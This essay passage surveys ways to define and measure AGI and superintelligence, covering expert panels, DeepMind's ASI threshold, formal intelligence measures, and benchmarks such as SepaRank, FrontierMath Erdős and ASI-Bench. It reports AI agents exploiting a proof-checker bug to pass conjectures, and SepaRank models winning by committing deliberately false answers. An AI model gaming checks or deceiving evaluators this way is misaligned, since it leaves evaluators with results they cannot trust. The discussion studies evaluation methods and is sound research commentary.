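A panel's standards may also change without notice. If experts get used to what AI can do and start to ask for more, they will take longer to agree that AGI has arrived, even though the definition stays the same. The institute's own report describes its AGI question in two ways. The main text refers to the 90th percentile of professionals and 90% of tasks, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is much harder than beating nine out of ten, so panelists who remember different versions could vote differently on the same AI.

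Forecasting a panel's opinion is also easy to confuse with forecasting an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, needed a correction because it confused the two. On one question, panelists had estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each outcome, but the institute presented their answers as probabilities of the outcomes. These can be very different. If everyone is certain that 30% of the panel will say AGI exists, the chance of a majority is close to zero. In the 2026 question, panelists avoid this problem by estimating the probability of a majority directly.

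The two approaches overlap in practice. Under the original Metaculus rules, the developers' "confident credible statement" can be enough to settle the question, and if anyone disputes it, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The institute's panel also has a written definition to apply. The approaches differ in how much they leave to the experts' judgment. Three people ruling on whether an AI explored 24 rooms have little room for opinion. The institute's hundreds of panelists have a great deal when they decide whether an AI beats the 90th percentile in every desk job, because nobody has measured that percentile for most jobs.

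A fixed rule is better for forecasting, even with tests as odd as these. People can compare this year's median forecast with last year's only if the criteria stay the same, and a company that wants to announce AGI can't change an Atari score by persuasion. But four old tests are a bad substitute for watching a system work when deciding whether to call it AGI. The most promising approach seems to be a combination of a written pass mark, several of Ng's work trials as evidence, and a small panel that may replace a defunct test with an equivalent one but must publish its reasons and votes.

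## Superintelligence defined against experts and organisations

Researchers agree that artificial superintelligence (ASI) must far exceed people, but they disagree about which people. Most definitions compare the AI with individuals. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the much higher threshold of outperforming tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

### Individuals and organisations

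In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with the best individuals. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from science to dealing with other people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying which humans or how much counts as "greatly". *AI as IA* (2025) points out that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field but can't work outside it.

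*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly requires AI to be "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" without specifying which humans. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, is more explicit and describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A press release from the institute requires only "most" cognitive tasks, so an AI that beat everyone at 600 tasks out of 1,000 would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. The Superhuman level in DeepMind's 2023 grid also requires an AI to outperform 100% of humans.

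Beating every individual is a weak requirement for work that no individual can do. Nobody could design a modern airliner alone, so an AI that designed half of one might outperform every person and still be far behind an aircraft manufacturer.

It's also unclear what counts as one AI. Suppose the best proofreader checks 10 pages an hour, an AI checks 50 with the same accuracy, and a team of 100 proofreaders checks 1,000. One copy of the AI is faster than any individual but slower than the team, while 21 copies would be faster than the team. If the AI can use copies of itself, it seems fair to compare it with a team rather than an individual.

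Organisations can be much cleverer than their members, but often only when they have time. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone trying to take chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can respond as quickly as an individual protecting their own gum, but only because the company has already worked out its procedures, perhaps over months or years. A fair comparison with an organisation must therefore give it time to plan.

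### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They chose this high threshold partly to avoid having to distinguish one AI from many, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

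The AI is compared with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology, textbooks and other knowledge available in 2010. They can organise themselves however works best, even if that means leaving the problem to their most brilliant member. The AI must reliably outperform this group, and do so at least about ten times faster.

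A group of 20,000 experts puts in 200,000 years of work, and the AI has about one year to surpass the result. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might well win such a contest in its own field, but it isn't an ASI because an ASI has to win in virtually every field.

Genewein and colleagues fixed the date because better technology makes people more capable, so a test that compares AI with people keeps getting harder to pass. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task, and no AI could pass a test that allowed this. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for the group to build an ASI. The actual decade supports them, because AI researchers started with 2010 technology and had better chips every year, yet GPT-3, which they had produced by 2020, was nowhere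 near superintelligent.

The fixed date also makes the threshold easier to reach than it first appears. An AI could beat the 2010 group and still lose to a 2026 research team that uses AI.

Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They place it between their AGI and their ASI. Calling it superintelligence is reasonable, since no person is an expert in everything.

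### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. Suppose an AI scores 80 out of 100 on a set of research problems by itself and 90 with the help of a thousand scientists. The scientists still add something, so the AI falls short. If a later model scores 97 either way, it meets the definition on those problems.

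This threshold is higher than the other one, possibly much higher. People who use AI can do far more than people with 2010 technology, so they might keep improving an AI's results long after the AI had overtaken the 2010 group.

Genewein and colleagues didn't adopt the criterion because they think it could lead readers to conclude, mistakenly, that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any useful thinking, someone would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

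That seems a better reason to change the name than to drop the test. Evaluators could run the test by comparing an AI working alone with the same AI plus a team of people, without having to recreate the conditions of 2010. They would need hard tasks, since even a team of mathematicians can't improve a calculator's addition. They would also need people who work well with AI, because a badly organised team might add nothing even to a mediocre system.

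### Standardised margins over expert teams

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) replaces words like "greatly" with a formula. The original Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki's scale ranks AI from level 0 (fixed automation) through level 4 (full AGI) to level 5 (superintelligence).

The AI and a team of experts do the same tasks under the same constraints. The tasks belong to families, each with at least five tasks. The AI's standardised margin in a family is:

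m = (AI's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the AI's lead (the difference between the two scores) across those tasks. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the average lead could be off by chance. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2, roughly the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. Coverage is the share of families in which the AI reaches that margin.

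Here is an invented example with four families and scores out of 100:

| Family | Tasks | AI | Experts | Standard deviation of differences | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 100 | 71 | 70 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Drug design | 25 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting | 64 | 63 | 60 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Software | 36 | 90 | 60 | 18 | 10.0 |

The AI reaches a margin of 2 in three of the four families, so its coverage is 75%. It counts as superhuman at contracts, where it leads by one point, but not at drug design, where it leads by ten. The margin measures how confident we can be that the AI is ahead rather than the size of its lead.

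Adding tasks makes an even smaller lead sufficient. If the standard deviation is 30 points, these are the smallest leads that give a margin of 2:

| Tasks in the family | Smallest sufficient lead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8 points |
| 25 | 12 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points |

A lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that an AI "greatly exceeds" people. A simple remedy would be to require a minimum lead as well as a minimum margin, or a large saving in time, as Genewein and colleagues do. The tests would also have to be hard enough to leave room for a large lead. If the experts average 95 out of 100, an AI can beat them by at most five points.

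Very small families have the opposite problem. With five tasks and normally distributed differences, an AI exactly as good as the experts would reach a margin of 2 about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in a large family.

Chojecki requires coverage of at least 95%, but also a margin of 2 in every family, so the coverage required is effectively 100%. The definition adds five conditions, including low costs, a record of adopting new tools and self-improvement that isn't slowing down in most families. An AI that far surpassed every expert team could therefore fail because its progress had started to slow. That seems wrong for a definition of superintelligence, although the self-improvement condition may be useful for predicting what the AI will do next.

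The scale also does not specify how many experts the team must include, and it allows the best automated systems to serve as the baseline instead, so an AI could in principle qualify by outperforming three specialists or another AI.

Chojecki proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI at level 3 ("baby AGI") will reach superintelligence in a finite time. One of these assumptions is that the AI's margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold, so the proof gives little independent reason to expect that outcome. The paper is theoretical and tests no real systems.

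### Whether anyone could observe the threshold

No one could run the comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe. If each expert cost $150,000 a year, 20,000 of them would cost $30 billion over ten years, and that would pay for a test on only one problem. The result would arrive long after the AI was out of date. The experts also couldn't forget what they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues concede that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". They add that we wouldn't recognise an ASI if we gave it only mundane tasks.

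AI systems can also be compared with small groups of experts instead of whole organisations. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Metaculus competition that compares the combined forecasts of the best AI systems with those of groups of about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions. Forecasting suits this kind of test because people's predictions can be combined with little coordination and later events show who was right. But beating ten forecasters is poor evidence that an AI could beat thousands of engineers who build on one another's work for years.

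Problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades provide another substitute, since that failure is a kind of human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to do in much longer than ten years. However, probably far fewer than tens of thousands of them had worked on it, and Sol could draw on everything they had published. Developers also choose which problems to try and which successes to announce.

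In 2025, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested testing whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. A developer could try this by training a model only on texts written before the theory, although there might be too few of them to produce a capable model. Genewein and colleagues think the ability to create whole new ways of thinking may be a hallmark of ASI. But Hassabis's test compares an AI with one person on one problem, so passing it wouldn't show that the AI could outperform an organisation.

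Someone also has to check the AI's work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. An evaluator who only counted accepted proofs could have mistaken the cheating for a breakthrough.

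We are therefore less likely to measure directly whether AI has passed the DeepMind threshold than to infer it from a long run of independently checked results in unrelated fields.

### Speed of learning instead of breadth

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, reject broad performance as the goal. They instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. SAI wouldn't need all these abilities from the start, and they would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

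Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their blind spots. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary computers can play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an AI with limited resources does better by concentrating on one kind of task, as AlphaFold did by predicting how proteins fold. Asking the same system to do laundry as well would probably make its predictions worse.

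Their measure has an advantage over a checklist of abilities, because the list of possible skills is endless. A tester could give an AI unfamiliar tasks and time how long it takes to learn them.

However, learning speed alone doesn't show which system is closer to SAI. Suppose one AI can master ten kinds of task in two hours each but can't learn anything else, while another can master a thousand kinds in 20 hours each. The first learns ten times faster, but the second is much closer to SAI, which must be able to learn any task humans can do. The definition therefore requires breadth in what an AI can learn, rather than in what it can already do. Learning ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games quickly, for instance, wouldn't be enough to meet it.

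Goldfeder and colleagues also want to stop anchoring benchmarks to human performance, but nobody can tell whether an AI has learned to exceed humans without knowing how well humans perform. Because Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", someone still has to decide which tasks beyond human ability are worth learning.

In December 2025, Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to the claim about human blind spots. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. In their view, human brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but hardly anyone cares about most possible problems.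 "General" can reasonably describe someone who could learn law, plumbing or medicine, even if they could never learn to play chess like a computer.

Recent models also weaken the case for specialisation. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, excels at both advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some seemingly general models send different tasks to different internal parts, so their success may come from specialisation inside the model. But if that counts as specialisation, an AI can be both specialised and broad.

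Breadth matters most in a comparison with organisations. To bring a drug to market, a company needs chemistry, statistics, law and negotiation, and a decision in one area affects the others. An AI that learned each skill quickly but forgot the previous one would do this badly. Goldfeder and colleagues would combine specialist models into larger systems where necessary, and Genewein and colleagues would let such a collective count as one ASI. If the collective outperformed the drug company, the number of models in it would hardly matter.

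A better test would measure breadth and speed together, for example by counting how many of 100 unfamiliar jobs an AI could learn to an expert team's standard within a week.

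## Measuring AI without a human baseline

People can grade a chess program's moves only while they understand chess better than it does. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines evaluators in 1970 asking grandmasters to grade the moves of Mac Hack VI, a program that won some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. This method would have ranked programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won games. About ten years later, a grandmaster who lost to a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman.

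Matches between programs still measured their relative strength. If one program regularly beats another, it is stronger, however far both are above people. This is how we know that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become much better than the best grandmasters.

Most work, unlike a game, has no clear win by which to measure an AI. If an AI finds cancer on a scan where the radiologists who wrote the answer key saw nothing, its answer is marked wrong. If the patient turns out to have cancer a year later, the AI was right, but somebody has to go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because doctors would refuse to give a drug they thought was wrong, so nobody would see whether it worked. Manheim also points out that driverless cars obey the speed limit, so we can't tell whether they would stay safer than people at much higher speeds.

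Without a game, researchers can define intelligence mathematically, have AI systems test one another, or set problems that nobody has solved.

### The Legg-Hutter formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. Their measure is:

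Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth.

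A higher score would mean that an agent earns more reward across all these environments, with the simple ones counting most. The score is absolute, so it doesn't change when someone builds a better agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum possible score. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, call this kind of "Universal AI" the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

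Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. It is formal, but nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. You would have to run all the shorter programs to see whether any of them did the same thing, but some would run for ever, and you couldn't always tell which.

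Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce estimates that eventually approach the true value, but it can't determine how close they are. They built a prototype test that generates random programs, runs an agent in each for a limited time and averages the rewards. Short programs appear more often in a random sample, so the average gives them the extra weight the measure requires.

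The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure a program's length. Suppose agent A gets a reward of 0.8 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent B gets 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. Two languages give these scores (with unrealistically short programs):

| Agent | Maze takes 3 bits, card game takes 6 | Maze takes 6 bits, card game takes 3 |
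|---|---|---|
| A | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.038 | 0.103 |

Changing the programming language can reverse the ranking. A program's lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That difference hardly matters for a program a million bits long, but the environments with the largest weights have very short programs. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine, which determines the language, gives it almost the maximum score. Nobody would choose such a contrived machine by accident, but the measure is less objective than it looks because there is no agreed rule for choosing a fair one.

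The preference for simple environments is also questionable. Legg and Hutter justify it with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how useful an AI would be. Simulating a hospital would take an enormously long program, so it would have almost no weight in the total, yet we care far more about how an AI performs in a hospital than in a maze.

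### SuperARC and the search for short programs

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the idea of short programs in a test that AI systems can take. The system must continue a sequence of digits or write a program that produces it. If the sequence is "01" repeated fifty times, a program can store all 100 digits or just repeat "01". SuperARC gives more credit for finding the rule than for copying out the digits. Testers can generate new sequences of any complexity, so contamination is less of a problem than with a fixed benchmark.

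The language models tested did badly, often copying a sequence instead of finding its rule. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concluded that progress between model versions was fragile and came mostly from memorising more training data. Their hybrid method did better on short binary sequences. It relies partly on a large table of outputs from very small programs, which shows how likely a random program is to produce each sequence. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra.

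The hybrid method's success is a good reason to doubt that SuperARC measures general intelligence. The method can't write a letter or plan a journey, so it beats language models much as a calculator would win an arithmetic test. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reply with a proof that compression and prediction are equivalent, meaning that a system that predicts data well can store it in less space, and vice versa. But the proof links compression and prediction of the same data, so an AI that predicts digits well may still be unable to predict how a court will rule.

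SuperARC gives an absolute score on its chosen sequences, and a higher score would show that a system is better at finding the rules behind them. SuperARC also has the problem of the reference machine, which is worst for short sequences.

### SepaRank, in which models write the questions

AI systems could also take turns setting each other questions, much as chess programs play matches. But a system could win with an unfair question, such as "What number am I thinking of?" It could also multiply two huge prime numbers and ask for the factors, which its opponent would have almost no chance of finding. A judge could reject such questions, but as AI improves, the judge would have to be at least as capable as the systems in the contest.

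SepaRank, a protocol from 2026, has no judge. Its designers call the approach adversarial psychometrics, because models earn points by writing questions that reveal differences between other models. A turn works like this:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer.
2. Other models, the solvers, each state the probability that the committed answer is "yes".
3. Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.
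4. The proposer's reward is larger when the solvers' probabilities are more spread out.

Suppose five solvers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is about 0.15, so the proposer gets a high reward. If the question is about a secret number, sensible solvers all give 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer gets no reward. The same happens with the prime numbers if no solver can factor the product and their probabilities all reflect this.

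The designers tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds. Each model proposed one question per round, and five of the others answered it. In one version of the game, the proposer wrote a short computer program whose output was the answer. In the other, it asked the question in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-4o mini stayed confident even though 40% of its answers were on the wrong side of 50%. Its average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

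SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks, and at 0.61 to 0.95 with individual benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the 11 models differed greatly in ability, and almost any reasonable test would put GPT-5.5 above GPT-4o mini. Separating the best models is harder, and in the ordinary-language game many models with neighbouring scores were statistically indistinguishable. Agreement with human-written tests also can't show that SepaRank will keep working once AI is too capable for those tests to measure.

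### Why false answers paid

A proposer in SepaRank doesn't have to commit to the true answer. In the program version, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much reward. This is probably because some solvers worked out the correct output while others expected a trick, so their probabilities differed. GPT-5.5 had the best score and was also the least honest proposer. It alternated true and false commitments on the same kind of question.

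Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished lower than its benchmark scores suggested, and it may have lost some points by being honest. It committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time, and 70% of its programs included an explanation of the calculation, which would have helped the solvers.

Solvers sometimes did best by ignoring the truth. In a further experiment, one model's question was whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and its committed answer was "no". Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max treated this proposer as unpredictable and answered 0.5, which guaranteed a modest penalty whatever the committed answer was.

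A higher SepaRank score therefore shows that a model is better than the others in the group at a mixture of reasoning, calibration and bluffing. Predicting what others will think is part of intelligence, and SepaRank is meant to measure it. But someone choosing a model to design a bridge has no use for bluffing, and a company that trained a model to win at SepaRank might be training it to deceive. In the program version, running the programs and penalising false commitments would help, but ordinary questions would again need a judge.

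SepaRank also gives only a ranking. It adjusts each score for the group's average and spread, so the average adjusted score is always zero. If every model improved equally at the game, the scores would barely change.

### Checking only the disputed step

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes critique-resilient benchmarking, which keeps human judges but gives them a much smaller task. Few people could confirm that a 50-page proof is correct, but a mathematician may be able to check whether one step follows from the step before it. An answer counts as correct if no rival model can point to an error that holds up when checked.

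One model, the author, writes a mathematics question and answers it. If any other model finds a real fault in the question or the author's answer, Marro and colleagues discard the question. SepaRank rewards questions with false answer keys, and this step should remove most of them. Another model then attempts the question. The author can accept its answer or claim that a specific step is wrong, and the two can debate the claim. A panel of other models votes, and people decide whenever the vote isn't unanimous.

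Let β be the answering model's strength and θ the question's difficulty. Marro and colleagues assume that:

Probability that the answer survives = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − θ))

An answerer whose strength equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one two units stronger succeeds about 88% of the time. A statistical model estimates β and θ together from who succeeded on what, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard. It also estimates how hard each author's questions tend to be.

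Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and produced 2,464 answers to one another's questions. The human judging took about 90 hours. The strength estimates had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions. They also predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

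Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI models to see whether a weak judge could handle stronger contestants. The rankings stayed almost the same even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the weakest model at answering. This is good evidence that judging a narrow claim is easier than solving the whole problem, but weaker evidence that people could judge a superintelligence, which might make errors too subtle for any human to recognise even after a rival pointed them out.

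An answer can also survive because every critic missed the mistake. To look for such cases, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check pairs of surviving answers for contradictions, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. It found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs, and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the leading models. Marro and colleagues suggest that the protocol will therefore miss fewer errors as models improve. This may be too optimistic, because the models may share blind spots.

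A higher β means that a model's answers survive criticism more often on questions of the same difficulty. It is again only a relative measure, since Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero. They can reassess old answers when better critics become available, so a model's estimated strength may fall even if the model hasn't changed. The method also requires errors that someone can identify, such as a false step in a proof. A dull novel or an unwise foreign policy may contain no single identifiable mistake.

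### Unsolved problems from Paul Erdős

Unsolved problems give a more direct measure of progress beyond what people have done. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of his conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal.

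An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, Astra solved both problems consistently, one in six out of six tries and the other in four out of four.

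The number of problems Astra solved depended partly on its budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test began, so Adamczewski and Bloom used Sol's, which were about half as high. Astra therefore had almost twice the intended budget, and it disproved a third conjecture at a real cost of $405, but they didn't count this result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems in all when given larger budgets and repeated attempts. This took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

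The third conjecture, Erdős's problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first n powers of two form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest number is smaller, down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number cannot fall below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ.

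A higher score means that an AI can solve more of these problems by itself within a fixed budget. The score is an absolute count, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how other models perform. METR's cost ratio doesn't apply here because there is no human cost to compare against.

The percentage is still a rough scale. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Proving one would settle all three, which could raise a model's score by 4.4 percentage points, more than Astra's entire score.

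The need for Lean probably lowers the scores, because an AI might find a brilliant argument and run out of money translating it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, its argument took up 18 pages. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that the paper could cite.

### How long the problems stay unsolved

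Most of the problems on the list may soon be solved. According to the benchmark page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), humans or AI had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. To avoid contamination, Epoch AI can compare a new model with older ones only on problems that were still open when the new model's training data ended, so each solution leaves fewer problems for later comparisons.

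OpenAI's release also shows why a fixed list is useful. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 major problems. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. That suggests some success on about 9% of them, but we can't compare this with Astra's 3%, because the problems and budgets differed and the 372 include partial progress.

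Anyone can check the Lean proofs in the release, but outsiders can't yet check how the model found them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The proofs are therefore evidence of what OpenAI's model and staff could achieve together, while the Erdős benchmark measures what a model can do alone for $300.

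Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark is another set of unsolved problems, and it doesn't require Lean. A purpose-built program checks each solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. This works when the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with unusual properties, but most open problems require a general proof. Adamczewski and Bloom add that Epoch AI removed two problems in July because the checking programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions, and that 10–40% of the set may have no solution of the required kind.

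### ASI-Bench and the withdrawal of guidance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, test research in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. They measure how much help an AI needs to complete each of 60 projects. The data, the goal and the scoring stay the same while the instructions change. In one project, the AI receives measurements of a physical system that changes over space and time, and has to predict what the system will do next. It gets one of four briefs:

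| Level | What the AI gets besides the goal and data | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The governing equation and a full procedure for solving it | 50.9 |
| B2 | The type of equation and suitable methods | 29.1 |
| B3 | No guidance on method | 26.6 |
| B4 | No guidance on method, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 |

The scores are averages over all 60 projects and 18 combinations of model and harness. Codex with Sol at its highest effort setting did best at B3, with 51.6. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code got 40.7, though from a single run. The published results don't include Astra.

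Most of the drop comes from removing the detailed procedure. Also removing the method's name lowers the score by only another 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AI's main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing one. This is plausible, but the full brief also specifies details such as parameter values. If the scoring favours results close to the reference solution, some of the drop could come from reasonable choices that differ from the reference. The AI may also be wasting effort on partial instructions, since B2 used 59% more tokens than B1 and was the most expensive level.

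The harness matters here too. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 across the four levels in its maker's own harness and 27.3 in Claude Code.

A higher score at B3 would show that an AI can carry out more of a research project without being told how. Zhou and colleagues mark each result against fixed criteria rather than against other models, so the scores are absolute. But even a score of 100 wouldn't show superintelligence, despite the benchmark's name. Every project has a reference solution that the benchmark's builders can reproduce, so full marks would mean doing research that people already know how to do. The results include no human researchers working from the same briefs, so a score of 51.6 could be above or far below what a good team would get in the same time.
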